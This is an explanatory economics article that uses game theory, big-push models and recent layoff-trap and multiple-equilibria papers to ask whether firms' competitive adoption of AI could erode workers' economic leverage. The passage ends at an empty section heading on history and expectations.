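# Competitive AI Adoption as a Coordination Failure: Can It Erode Human Economic Leverage?

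## What is economic leverage, and when is losing it a coordination failure?

Competitive AI adoption occurs when firms hand work to AI systems because their rivals are doing so or soon may. They may hand over a task, such as answering customers' emails, or a decision about how to do a task, such as which supplier to use. Both are forms of AI delegation, in which an AI system takes the place of a person. Firms usually expect delegation to lower costs or speed up decisions, and they risk losing customers to rivals that delegate if they hold back. Economists and AI researchers have begun to examine whether these choices, each sensible for the firm that makes it, could together deprive people of much of their influence over the economy.

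The broadest version of the claim is gradual disempowerment, the argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and competition between firms is a major cause in their account. They expect a company that insists on close human oversight to lose ground to companies that give it up.

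To establish a narrower version of the claim, it is enough to specify some firms and the profits they earn under each combination of choices, then show that they end up delegating more to AI than is good for them or for their workers. Macroeconomists have studied similar outcomes for decades as coordination failures, so their models are a natural place to test the claim. But "firms automate too much", "the economy is stuck in a worse state" and "people lose power" are separate propositions, and proving one does not prove the others.

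### Four sources of leverage

Economic leverage is people's ability to influence economic outcomes because others need their work, spending, capital or consent. It rests mainly on being able to withhold these things. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes this idea from the biology of cooperating species, where a partner has leverage if it can withhold something the other needs, and adds the ability to harm the other side. Workers on strike, for example, withhold their labor and also cause their employer losses.

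Labor is the most familiar source of leverage. Workers can stop working, and an employer with no substitute has to take their demands seriously. In bargaining theory, an outside option is what a party gets if the talks fail, and bargaining power is the share of the gains from an agreement that a party secures. Bargaining power is narrower than leverage. For example, a union could keep winning half of the gains and still lose leverage because AI has improved the employer's outside option. Wage and employment models measure labor leverage best. They yield wages, the number of jobs and the labor share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say the American labor share has been around 60 percent for over a century.

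People also have leverage as customers. They can boycott a company, but their ordinary purchases matter more because they steer what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, according to the same source. Most households pay for what they buy out of wages, so their leverage as customers depends heavily on their leverage as workers. An economic model can measure this customer leverage if it tracks how wages become sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), for instance, tracks workers' total income, spending on one sector's goods, and owners' profits.

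Ownership of capital could outlast both. People who hold shares, land or pension funds receive income even if no one wants their labor, and in principle they can vote their shares or move their money. A model of wages and employment typically records profits as a total, so it doesn't show who owns the firms, or whether the owners direct them or only collect dividends.

Political consent is the hardest to model mathematically. Governments need citizens to vote, pay taxes and obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Wage and employment figures can't confirm or refute that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the loss of political influence as a consequence of losing economic leverage, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

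Even when a model produces a number, that number is income, and people can keep their income after they lose their leverage. A household that lives on a government payment may spend as much as it did when it lived on a salary, but it no longer has any work to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call one such outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their say in economic decisions shrinks.

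### Two firms, two games

Suppose two firms in one town each sell partly to the other's employees. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep its staff or automate, meaning replace workers with AI. A firm that keeps its staff can still use AI to make them more productive, which economists call augmentation. The profits below are invented for illustration.

| | Game one | Game two |
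|---|---|---|
| Both keep staff | 10 each | 10 each |
| Both automate | 6 each | 6 each |
| One automates alone: profit of the automator | 12 | 8 |
| One automates alone: profit of the firm that keeps staff | 4 | 4 |

In game one, if one firm keeps its staff, the other earns 12 by automating and 10 by keeping its own staff. If one firm automates, the other earns 6 by automating and 4 by keeping its staff. Automating is better by 2 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a firm whatever its rivals do. Both firms therefore automate and earn 6 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept their staff. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

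The problem comes from an externality, an effect on others that the party causing it does not pay for. A firm that automates gains 2 and costs its rival 6, because the workers it dismisses were the rival's customers. When one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales, the effect is called a demand externality.

If the two managers in game one promised each other to keep their staff, each would still gain 2 by breaking the promise, whether or not they believed the other would keep it. Foresight doesn't help either, since both managers can see every payoff in the table and still automate. To keep both firms from automating, something has to change the payoffs, such as a contract with an enforceable penalty above 2, or years of dealings in which each firm can punish the other for cheating.

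Game two changes only the lone automator's payoff, which is now 8, perhaps because customers with money to spend prefer the firm that still has staff. A firm now does best to keep its staff if its rival does (earning 10 rather than 8), and still does best to automate if its rival automates (6 rather than 4). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Game two has two equilibria in which each firm makes a definite choice, one where both keep staff and one where both automate. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that the same economy could settle into any of two or more self-consistent outcomes.

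They arise because the firms' choices are strategic complements, meaning that each firm finds a choice more attractive as more firms make it. In game two, a firm that automates instead of keeping its staff loses 2 if its rival keeps its staff and gains 2 if its rival automates. In game one, a firm gained 2 by automating whatever its rival did, so the choices were not strategic complements.

The outcome now depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If a firm thinks its rival will keep its staff with probability p, it expects to earn 4 + 6p by keeping its own and 6 + 2p by automating, so it keeps them only if p is above one half. The same firms with the same technology earn 10 each if both expect the other to keep staff, and 6 each if both expect the other to automate. Exchanging promises to keep staff can help, because a manager who believes the rival's promise has no reason to break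 their own. But a firm that intends to automate also has a motive to promise, because it earns 8 rather than 6 if its rival keeps staff.

Risk dominance is one criterion for guessing where such an economy ends up. It selects the equilibrium whose strategy is safer when others' behavior is uncertain. With two firms, that strategy is the better reply to a rival that is equally likely to keep its staff or automate. In game two, the strategies tie. If the lone automator's profit rises from 8 to 9, automation becomes risk dominant, because a firm must now be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep its staff before it keeps its own. Both firms keeping their staff is still an equilibrium and still pays both more. If the lone automator's profit rises above 10, that equilibrium disappears and the firms face the dilemma of game one. Better AI could raise the profit in this way until each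 firm would automate even if it trusted its rival to keep its staff.

In the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, Tyran makes the same conversion with different payoffs and attributes coordination failure to uncertainty about the other player rather than to a conflict of interest.

### From shoe factories to the "big push"

The macroeconomic idea is older than the game theory now used to express it. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) planned the development of a region where he assumed about a quarter of the population was wholly or partly unemployed. He argued that if 20,000 of these people went to work in a large shoe factory, it would have trouble selling its output, because they would not spend all their wages on shoes. If a million of them went to work across a whole range of industries that make what workers buy, each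 industry's workers would be customers for the others. No single investor would count that benefit, so Rosenstein-Rodan wanted someone to plan the new industries together, like one huge firm.

Peter Diamond arrived at multiple equilibria in a different way, in a model he circulated as a working paper and published in 1982. *Aggregate Demand Management In Search Equilibrium* (Diamond 1980) describes an island where people gather coconuts but a taboo forbids them to eat the ones they have picked. Anyone who climbs a tree must then find someone to swap with, so the climb is worth the effort only if enough other people are carrying coconuts. Both high and low levels of trade can therefore sustain themselves. The island's economy has two separate problems. It may settle in the wrong steady state, and even in a steady state with trade, people climb too few trees because they ignore the benefit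 to strangers who will later be looking for a trading partner.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, identified the structure that Diamond's model shares with several others. V(x, e) is the payoff to one agent who takes action x while everyone else takes action e. V₁ is the effect on that payoff of a small increase in x, and V₂ is the effect of a small increase in e.

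- A spillover exists if V₂ is not zero: what others do changes the agent's payoff.
- Strategic complementarity exists if V₁₂ is positive: when others do more, the return to doing more oneself goes up.

In a symmetric equilibrium each agent has done the best it can alone, so V₁ = 0. The best common action requires V₁ + V₂ = 0. A spillover (V₂ ≠ 0) is therefore enough to make an equilibrium inefficient, even if it is the only one. Multiple equilibria require complementarity strong enough that, somewhere, an agent's best action rises at least one for one with everyone else's. If spillovers always run in the same direction, all agents rank the equilibria the same way. They prefer more activity when it helps others and less when it hurts others, as automation does when it causes other firms to lose customers.

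*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) found that Rosenstein-Rodan's argument about factories needed another assumption. If a factory adds to other firms' sales only by paying out its profits, a factory that loses money shrinks the market and worsens the next investor's prospects, so the economy has only one equilibrium. A big push, in which investments are profitable only if many firms make them together, requires factories that enlarge other firms' markets even when they lose money themselves.

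Wages can do this. In one of their models, people work at home for a wage of 1, and a factory must pay 1 + v to draw them away. The economy has L workers. A factory uses up F of them as a fixed cost, after which each further worker makes a units of output, where a home worker makes one. A lone factory loses money if

L(1 − (1 + v)/a) < F(1 + v),

while factories in every sector at once make money if

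a(L − F) > L(1 + v).

With 100 workers, a = 2 and a wage premium of v = 0.5, both conditions hold for any fixed cost between about 17 and 25. At a fixed cost of 20, a lone factory loses 5, but each factory earns 10 if every sector builds one. If the wage premium is zero, the range disappears and no fixed cost allows both equilibria. The second equilibrium depends on the premium because the extra wages one firm pays add to demand for other firms' goods.

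### The strict sense and the loose one

According to Howitt (2001), in *Coordination Failures*, an older Keynesian literature applied the term "coordination failure" to depressions in which wage and price adjustment failed to bring markets into balance. Since the 1980s, macroeconomists have used it for multiple equilibria of the kind Cooper and John analyzed. In this strict sense, a coordination failure means being stuck in the worse of several equilibria. In the loose sense, it is any case where individually rational choices leave the group worse off. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Coordination Failures*, use a similarly broad meaning, with examples that include overfishing and tax competition between countries.

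Game two can produce a coordination failure in the strict sense, but game one is a coordination failure only in the loose sense. It is better to reserve the unqualified term for the strict sense because the remedies differ. In game two, a government can shift the firms' expectations and then step back once both are keeping their staff, whereas in game one the firms would return to automating as soon as the government stepped back.

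Recent models of AI adoption differ on whether it is a coordination failure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that automation is a dominant strategy, and describe their result as "a true externality rather than a coordination failure". Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reverse the payroll link, so that layoffs shrink the market that would have supported jobs at other firms, and find two equilibria.

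Howitt raises a serious objection to the strict kind of model. Unless it explains which equilibrium the economy will reach, it has little empirical content, and it assumes that people anticipate one another's actions very precisely yet cannot agree on a good outcome. Risk dominance partly answers the objection by selecting an equilibrium, but on its own it does not show how firms reach it.

People can also lose leverage when firms have no coordination problem. The payoffs in both games are profits, and workers affect them only as customers. Suppose each firm earned 14 when both automate. Automating would then be the dominant strategy in game one, and both firms automating would be their best joint outcome, but workers would still lose their jobs. Whether this was a coordination failure in the loose sense would depend on whether workers belong to "the group" and how their losses are weighed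 against the extra profit. Mohseni makes a related point about bargaining between humans and AI. An agreement can be peaceful and efficient and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down.

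## Can competing firms replace too many workers even when all foresee the harm?

In game one, two firms automated because the invented payoffs rewarded it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive similar payoffs from firms' costs and workers' spending. In the June 2026 version of their model, every firm knows exactly how many sales it and the other firms will lose because of its layoffs, yet the firms still automate more than is good for their own profits. The algebra is short and correct. The dispute is over how far the result applies beyond one group of firms, because the money they save on wages may be spent by someone else.

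### Deriving the gap

N identical firms sell the same product. Each has L task-positions, all filled by workers at first, and chooses what share α of them to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so each automated task saves

s = w − c.

Integrating AI also costs money, and each additional task costs more to automate because firms start with the easiest ones. A firm that automates a share α of its tasks pays ½kα² per task-position, where k measures integration friction.

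Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, from a new job or from government payments. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

In the baseline, owners spend none of their profits on the product, and a fixed amount of spending comes from outside the sector. Every firm makes the same quantity whether people or AI do the work. The price adjusts until everything sells, so each firm receives an equal share of total spending.

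Compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit per task-position changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²,

where ᾱ is the average share automated across all N firms. A firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of that average. If it automates slightly more, it saves s, loses ℓ/N in sales and pays kα in friction, so it stops at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms could set one common rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The difference between the two rates is

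ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

These formulas hold when both rates lie between 0 and 1. The first does not depend on what rivals do, so it gives a dominant strategy. A manager will choose the same rate whether or not they can predict rivals' layoffs.

### Ten firms, and then more

With the wage set at 1 and illustrative values from the paper (c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1), each automated task saves the firm 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales. Ten competing firms each automate 66.5 percent of their tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35 percent. Automating 35 percent would raise profit by about 0.061 per task-position, while automating 66.5 percent raises it by only 0.012.

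Suppose the ten firms have agreed on 35 percent and one raises its rate to 66.5. Its gain rises from 0.061 to 0.111, while the gain of each other firm falls to 0.050. Together, the other nine lose twice as much as the one firm adds. If nine firms are already at 66.5 percent and one stays at 35, that firm ends up 0.038 below its profit before AI arrived. In both cases, a firm is better off by about 0.050 at the higher rate.

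The gap widens with the number of firms:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task-position | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 56% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

A monopolist has no gap because it bears the full loss of sales its layoffs cause. With two firms, each bears half of the loss it causes, and with ten, each bears a tenth. Two firms are enough to produce half of the largest possible gap.

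The monopolist's workers still lose about a quarter of their income. The benchmark is joint profit, so workers' losses count only to the extent that they reduce sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider an imaginary planner who puts some weight on workers' income. With these numbers, a planner who gave one-third of the weight to workers' income and two-thirds to profits would allow no automation.

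The size of the gap depends heavily on λ, and half of workers' income is a lot to spend in a single industry. If they spend 5 percent there, ten firms automate about 70 percent of tasks, only slightly more than the joint optimum of 66.5 percent. A large λ makes more sense if the "sector" stands for the whole mass market. But then its firms sell different things, and a monopolist in one industry would push most of the lost sales onto other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly argue that a single-sector model understates the problem. This spillover also means that their reassuring result about monopoly holds only if workers' lost spending would all have gone to the monopolist.

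### Better AI, lower wages, new firms and owners who spend

The paper relaxes the baseline in several ways, and the gap survives most of them.

If AI produces more per task than a worker, a firm that automates more than its rivals also gains market share, which gives it a second reason to automate. When every firm does this, market shares stay the same and the price falls. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character who has to keep running to stay in place. If outside buyers spend 0.6 per task-position and AI produces 20 percent more per task than a worker, the ten firms automate about 79 percent of tasks. Their joint optimum stays at 35 percent, because the extra output brings no extra money into the sector.

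Falling wages narrow the gap between how much the firms automate and their joint optimum. As layoffs push wages down, replacing a worker saves less, and each layoff removes less spending. At a wage of 0.6, the ten firms would automate about 28 percent of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 9 percent. Automation becomes unprofitable only when the wage falls to about 0.31. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably call this cure Pyrrhic, because workers who keep their jobs then earn barely more than the AI costs.

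Free entry doesn't help much either. Low profits keep some firms out, but each remaining firm still bears only its own share of the lost sales. The paper finds one odd exception, when there are no frictions and automation would hurt the firms jointly. If entry is moderately expensive, the market may have few enough firms that none automates. One more entrant would lead them all to automate, and its profit would then not cover the cost of entry. It therefore stays out, which protects both the incumbents and their workers.

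Owners' spending reduces automation only slightly. Even if owners spent half of their profits on the sector's product, the ten firms would automate 63.6 percent of tasks instead of 66.5, because most of that spending also goes to rivals. The gap closes completely only as the share approaches 100 percent. But this extension counts only what owners spend inside the sector, so it leaves out what they spend or invest elsewhere in the economy.

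### Very cheap AI ends the dilemma

Without frictions, a firm automates either everything or nothing. It automates everything if s exceeds ℓ/N, and the firms are jointly worse off for it if s is below ℓ. A prisoner's dilemma therefore requires

ℓ/N < s < ℓ.

With the numbers above and ten firms, the dilemma arises only if AI costs between 65 and 96.5 percent of the wage. At 30 percent, universal automation raises every firm's profit, so the owners have no dilemma. More generally, sufficiently cheap AI removes the dilemma because s rises toward the full wage as the cost of AI falls toward zero, while ℓ stays below the full wage unless workers spend everything they earn on this one product and recover none of their lost income after a layoff.

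The gap between the competing firms' automation rate and the joint optimum lasts longer when frictions make AI harder to install. While both rates are below 100 percent, the cost of AI doesn't affect the gap, because cheaper AI raises both rates equally. The paper's claim that better AI widens the gap depends on better AI raising output per task. But better AI may also be easier to install. If the friction k falls from 1 to 0.5, the ten firms automate everything, while the joint optimum is 70 percent. If k is 0.35 or below, the joint optimum is also to automate everything, so the gap is zero.

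At that point workers live on 30 percent of their former pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading zero excess automation as good news. They describe the remaining problem as a failure of distribution, since firms earn profits but workers do not regain their lost wages. In that case they would replace their preferred remedy, a tax on each automated task, with a basic income funded from profits. The model's measure of excess automation is therefore a poor guide to economic leverage, because workers are weakest when it is zero.

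Cheap AI also weakens the paper's proposed empirical test, which looks for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. In the worked example, profits are slightly higher than before AI, but the firms miss a larger gain that nobody can observe. Profits fall below their old level only if s < ℓ(2 − 1/N), which here means AI costs more than 33.5 percent of the wage. An industry could therefore lay off half its staff, report record profits and still be automating too much by the paper's standard.

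### Who gains when the price falls?

In the baseline, the firms never produce less. When workers spend less, the price drops until the same quantity sells, so buyers save what the firms lose in revenue.

Suppose again that outside buyers spend 0.6 per task-position. If the ten firms automate 66.5 percent of tasks rather than 35, the price falls from about 0.98 to 0.87. Outside buyers get 69 percent of the output instead of 61, and the sector's workers get 31 percent instead of 39. Workers who keep their jobs can buy about 13 percent more. Measured in goods, much of the firms' lost profit is a transfer from workers and owners to other customers, though the paper calls it a deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody receives.

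Whether automation wastes anything depends on what the dismissed workers do with their time. In a textbook labor market, the last worker hired values free time about as highly as the wage. If all the dismissed workers feel that way, the cheapest way to make the fixed output is to automate until friction uses up the saving, at s/k, or 70 percent. A very large number of competing firms would end up at that level, and the "cooperative" 35 percent looks more like the choice of a cartel protecting its revenue. If instead free time is worth nothing to the workers, and the 30 percent of pay they recover is what they now produce in worse jobs, automating a task uses AI that costs 0.3 to release labor worth 0.3, so any friction makes it wasteful. In this case, the firms automate far too much, but so would a monopolist, because the waste comes from idle workers and not from sales lost to rivals.

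Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that when AI raises output, lower prices let each dollar buy more, so their money-based measure understates the real gain. They do not claim that more productive AI makes people worse off on balance. In the case where AI produces 20 percent more per task, the sector's workers earn less money than in the baseline but can buy about 2 percent more of the product.

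Spending in the model depends only on incomes, so a lower price never brings more money into the sector. Real customers may spend more when prices fall, and firms that sell more may need more workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for openings and product demand determines the number of openings. AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when sales respond weakly to price, and almost nothing when they respond strongly. The simulation isn't evidence about any actual industry, but it suggests that holding output fixed could account for much of the displacement.

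### Does the lost spending come back?

The more general objection is that income does not vanish when it stops being wages. Economists raised it in February 2026 against a widely discussed scenario from Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs reduce consumer spending and then drag down the economy. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that if labor's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, the difference goes to the owners of capital, who spend some of it and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that prices will fall until most people can afford a great deal of what AI produces, though not everyone will be happy with the result.

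*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026) argues from national accounts that if the economy produces more, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must have risen, because output can't go anywhere else. This is true by definition, so measured output can't boom while all spending collapses. But firms could still cut production because they can't sell what they make. Flight accepts that a lasting contraction is possible if labor income falls and nothing else rises to offset it.

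Falling interest rates normally offset the drop in workers' spending. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so moving income from workers to owners raises total saving. With more money available to lend, interest rates fall, and borrowing to build or buy things becomes more attractive. Rates keep falling until other spending replaces what workers no longer spend. Individual firms and workers may still suffer badly, but the economy as a whole still has enough customers.

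Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out the conditions under which this would fail. On a hypothetical island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over only the fishing, all the workers move to picking coconuts and may end up better off. If machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing and demand falls to the owners' 200 items a day, even if the machines could supply thousands.

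Imas then works through a numerical example of a larger economy. Before AI, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. The average spending rate, weighted by income, is 0.62. People also consume 38 units regardless of income. Output equals consumption, so it is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers the average spending rate to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so the fixed part of consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

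Imas doesn't expect this dramatic result to happen. The essay argues that labor's share would have to fall very far, that people keep finding new things to want, and that governments would step in first. But labor's share may not have to fall that far, depending on how much the fixed part of consumption rises. If it rises only to 40, output drops below 100 once labor's share falls below about 57 percent. If it rises to 57, labor's share has to fall below about 33 percent. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on how people respond to cheap goods as on how many of them lose their jobs.

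It also depends on investment, which this version sets at zero. When Imas adds it, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37. Extra saving leads to lost production because interest rates have a floor, and without that floor Albrecht's argument holds.

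Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer the objection in an appendix, arguing that owners will spend their extra income on luxuries and financial assets rather than mass-market goods. They add that mass-market firms can't quickly move into those markets, because their factories, brands and staff are suited to a different business. Displaced workers have historically had large, lasting earnings losses, so new jobs will replace only part of their income. Minimum wages and subsistence needs also keep wages from falling all the way to the cost of AI.

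These are decent reasons to think that mass-market firms will lose customers, but much weaker reasons to think that total demand will fall. If spending shifts from supermarkets to yacht builders, an investor who holds shares in both may come out even.

The authors concede more about interest rates. In the appendix, they accept that in an economy without frictions, lower rates shift the lost demand elsewhere, and that standard theory then provides no case for a corrective tax. The loss is real only if interest rates are already near zero or financial markets are incomplete, for example because displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. The authors call this part "a robustness argument rather than a model result" and are working on a fuller model. Their main theorem therefore shows that a group of firms can hurt its own profits, but whether the country also ends up poorer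 depends on conditions that the theorem doesn't include.

The condition on interest rates may not hold now. The economist MacDonell, quoted on Finviz, said the American economy was far from a liquidity trap, where cutting rates no longer helps, and that the Federal Reserve had room to cut. A large enough shift of income toward owners could change that by pushing rates down.

Even if total demand holds up, households can lose. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which prices adjust freely and all output finds a use, but households can't insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. In one scenario, automation hits low-skilled work hard, makes it harder to move up, renders existing equipment obsolete and enriches a small group of owners. Household consumption and the capital stock both end up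 lower than they would without automation. In another, with larger productivity gains and wider ownership, both end up higher. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar chose several of the key parameters to create a stress test and does not claim that the bad outcome is inefficient. Still, the model is a useful check on the objection that the income goes to someone, because the recipients may not be the people who used to earn it.

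### Too little saving, and workers who cannot borrow

The economy in Imas's example shrinks because owners save too much, whereas in *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, it shrinks because of too little saving. As Imas describes their model, young people work, some of them writing software, and save for old age, and their savings finance the next generation's equipment. When software starts to last longer, programmers do well at first, but the accumulated code eventually reduces demand for their work and wages fall. The young then save less, the stock of equipment shrinks and wages fall further.

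In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later settles 4.2 percent below where it began, with wages down by a quarter and capital down by 65 percent. If people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology makes everyone permanently better off. The early generation gains at the expense of later ones, and no firm ignores the harm it does to its rivals. Preventing the decline would require the early generation to give something up. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a lot of time to react.

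Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025) is closer to the layoff trap, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat it as the work most closely related to their own. In its model, displaced workers need time to move to new work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore that hardship when they decide how much to automate. This problem arises even with a single firm, and a planner would slow automation for the workers' sake. The layoff trap requires at least two firms, and even a planner who cared only about profits would slow automation.

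The difference matters for the reply about interest rates because one of that reply's two conditions is that displaced workers can't borrow, the friction Beraja and Zorzi study. If this friction is what makes the loss real, their account may explain the harm better, and breaking up or merging firms would do little to reduce it.

### Only one equilibrium

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deny that this is a coordination failure in the strict sense, and Cooper and John's test supports them. A firm's gain from automating one more task, s − ℓ/N − kα, does not depend on what the other firms do. The firms' choices are therefore not strategic complements, there is only one equilibrium, and promises of restraint would achieve no more than they did in game one.

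A second equilibrium needs automation by some firms to encourage it in others, but some natural additions to the model have the opposite effect. If layoffs push wages down, each firm saves less by automating when its rivals have already done so. Re-employment can have a similar effect. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an extension by Takuma Kimura in which displaced workers find it harder to get new jobs as average automation rises. If their prospects worsen at a steady rate, each further layoff reduces sales more when rivals have automated heavily, so a firm has more reason to hold back.

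Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, instead assumes that weak demand squeezes profit margins and that squeezed firms automate faster. Layoffs at one firm would then lead to layoffs at others. But Chen builds this feedback into an equation for labor's share of income rather than deriving it from a firm's choice. In the layoff trap model, a firm whose sales have dropped still saves s and loses ℓ/N on its next automated task, so it has no new reason to automate faster. For layoffs to spread from firm to firm, a shrinking market has to make workers less worth keeping, for instance because employing them involves a fixed cost that only a large market can cover.

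## Can the same economy settle in either a high-employment or an automated state?

Banerjee and Wang build their model around the fixed cost of keeping staff. A law office or design studio can rent AI by the request, so its AI bill shrinks when customers stay away, but its payroll doesn't. In Murphy and colleagues' big push model, the fixed cost was the factory instead.

This model can have two equilibria for the same firms and technology, unlike the layoff trap, where automation is a dominant strategy. The logic holds up well, even when wages can fall. But with the paper's numbers, both equilibria exist only in a narrow range of cases, and fairly small changes to the assumptions remove one of them.

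### Staff as a fixed cost

The model describes a local economy, such as a city, with many service firms in different lines of business. They all use AI. An augmented firm also keeps a full team of ℓ workers at a wage of w. An automated firm dismisses a share d of that team. (In the layoff trap, ℓ stood for lost sales. Here it is the size of a team.)

The size of the firms' common market is

M = M̄ + μwL,

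where M̄ is demand that doesn't depend on their payrolls, such as exports, L is the number of people they employ, and μ is the share of wages that comes back to them as sales. In the baseline, the firms' owners and the AI developer spend their additional income elsewhere.

If a share x of firms keep full teams, a single firm's gain from augmentation over automation is

G(x) = κM(x) − dℓw.

An automated firm saves dℓw in payroll. An augmented firm earns κ more profit, before payroll, on each dollar of market size, because customers value work that a person has customized, checked or taken responsibility for. Each firm is too small to affect M, so it ignores what its own workers spend.

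In the layoff trap, a firm's revenue was the same whether people or AI did the work, which corresponds to κ = 0. G is then negative whatever other firms do. If κ is positive, a larger market makes a team more valuable, so each firm's payroll gives other firms a reason to keep theirs. As long as wages don't fall too far, the firms' choices are strategic complements and G rises with x. There are three possibilities:

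- If G is positive even when all firms automate, every firm keeps its full team.
- If G is negative even when no firm automates, every firm automates.
- If G is negative when all firms automate and positive when none does, both outcomes are equilibria. Between them lies a tipping point x*, where G is zero.

The paper's central case sets μ at 0.61 and the payroll of all the full teams at 1, and the market is worth 2.61 if nobody automates. Automation displaces 37.5 percent of each team (d = 0.375) and saves 0.375. A full team earns an extra 15 cents per dollar of market size (κ = 0.15), so it is worth keeping only if the market exceeds 0.375/0.15, or 2.5.

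When every firm keeps its team, the market is 2.61, which is above 2.5, and G is 0.15 × 2.61 − 0.375, or about +0.017. When every firm automates, the lost wages reduce spending by about 0.23, so the market shrinks to 2.38 and G is about −0.018. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The market is 2.5 when 51.9 percent of firms keep full teams, so x* = 0.519.

G depends only on the difference between the two profit margins. Suppose, for illustration, that the margins are 0.45 with a full team and 0.30 without one. A firm's profit is then:

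| | All other firms keep full teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its full team | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| This firm automates | 0.158 | 0.089 |

This is game two again. Profits roughly halve when everyone automates, yet no firm can gain by rehiring on its own. Even in the automated state, firms employ 62.5 percent of their former staff.

### Wages may fall, but only a little

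An obvious reply is that wages will fall until people are worth hiring again. Banerjee and Wang allow for this. Lower wages make a team cheaper, but they also reduce what the remaining workers can spend. G still rises with x if

κμ(w + Lw′) > dℓw′,

where w′ is how much the wage rises when firms employ one more worker. That worker adds w + Lw′ to total wages, because everyone else's pay also rises slightly. A share μ of the money reaches local firms, and a firm with a full team earns κ more on it than an automated firm does. The right-hand side is the increase in the payroll that a firm could save by automating.

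With the central numbers, κμ is about 0.09, so the condition allows only a small fall in wages. If wages were 5.6 percent lower in the automated state than in the high-employment state, a firm in the automated state would do better to rebuild its team, and only the high-employment equilibrium would remain. The automated state can therefore be an equilibrium only if wages fall by less than 6 percent when firms shed more than a third of their staff.

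The same economy could settle in either state if workers readily leave their jobs when pay drops, provided they don't take similar jobs in the same city, where they would keep spending. The automated state can still persist if workers move away or stop working for pay, or if employers don't cut wages. Many displaced workers do move away or stop working for pay, but this explanation is narrower than "layoffs reduce demand".

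### Who loses in the automated state

Whenever both equilibria exist, the high-employment one is better for the local economy as a whole. There, the extra profit from a full team covers the wages of the workers whom automation would displace, and those wages are at least what the workers' time is worth to them elsewhere. Any benefit to customers and the additional sales at other firms are further gains.

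Owners might prefer the automated state if wages fall far enough, because an automated firm pays less to the workers it keeps. With the margins in the table, wages there would have to be at least 17 percent lower, and at such wages the automated state would no longer be an equilibrium. In the worked example, workers and owners therefore both lose from automation, which makes the automated state a coordination failure in the strict sense.

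The local scope of the model matters a lot, however, because payments to the AI developer leave the city, as does the owners' additional spending in the baseline. Banerjee and Wang count payments to the developer as a loss. For the world as a whole, this is correct only if the price of AI equals the cost of supplying it. If the developer makes a large profit on each request, some of the city's loss is a gain elsewhere. The model is therefore better suited to explaining how a city declines than how a country does. At the national level, it is again unclear where the lost spending goes, as it was with the layoff trap.

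### History and expectations

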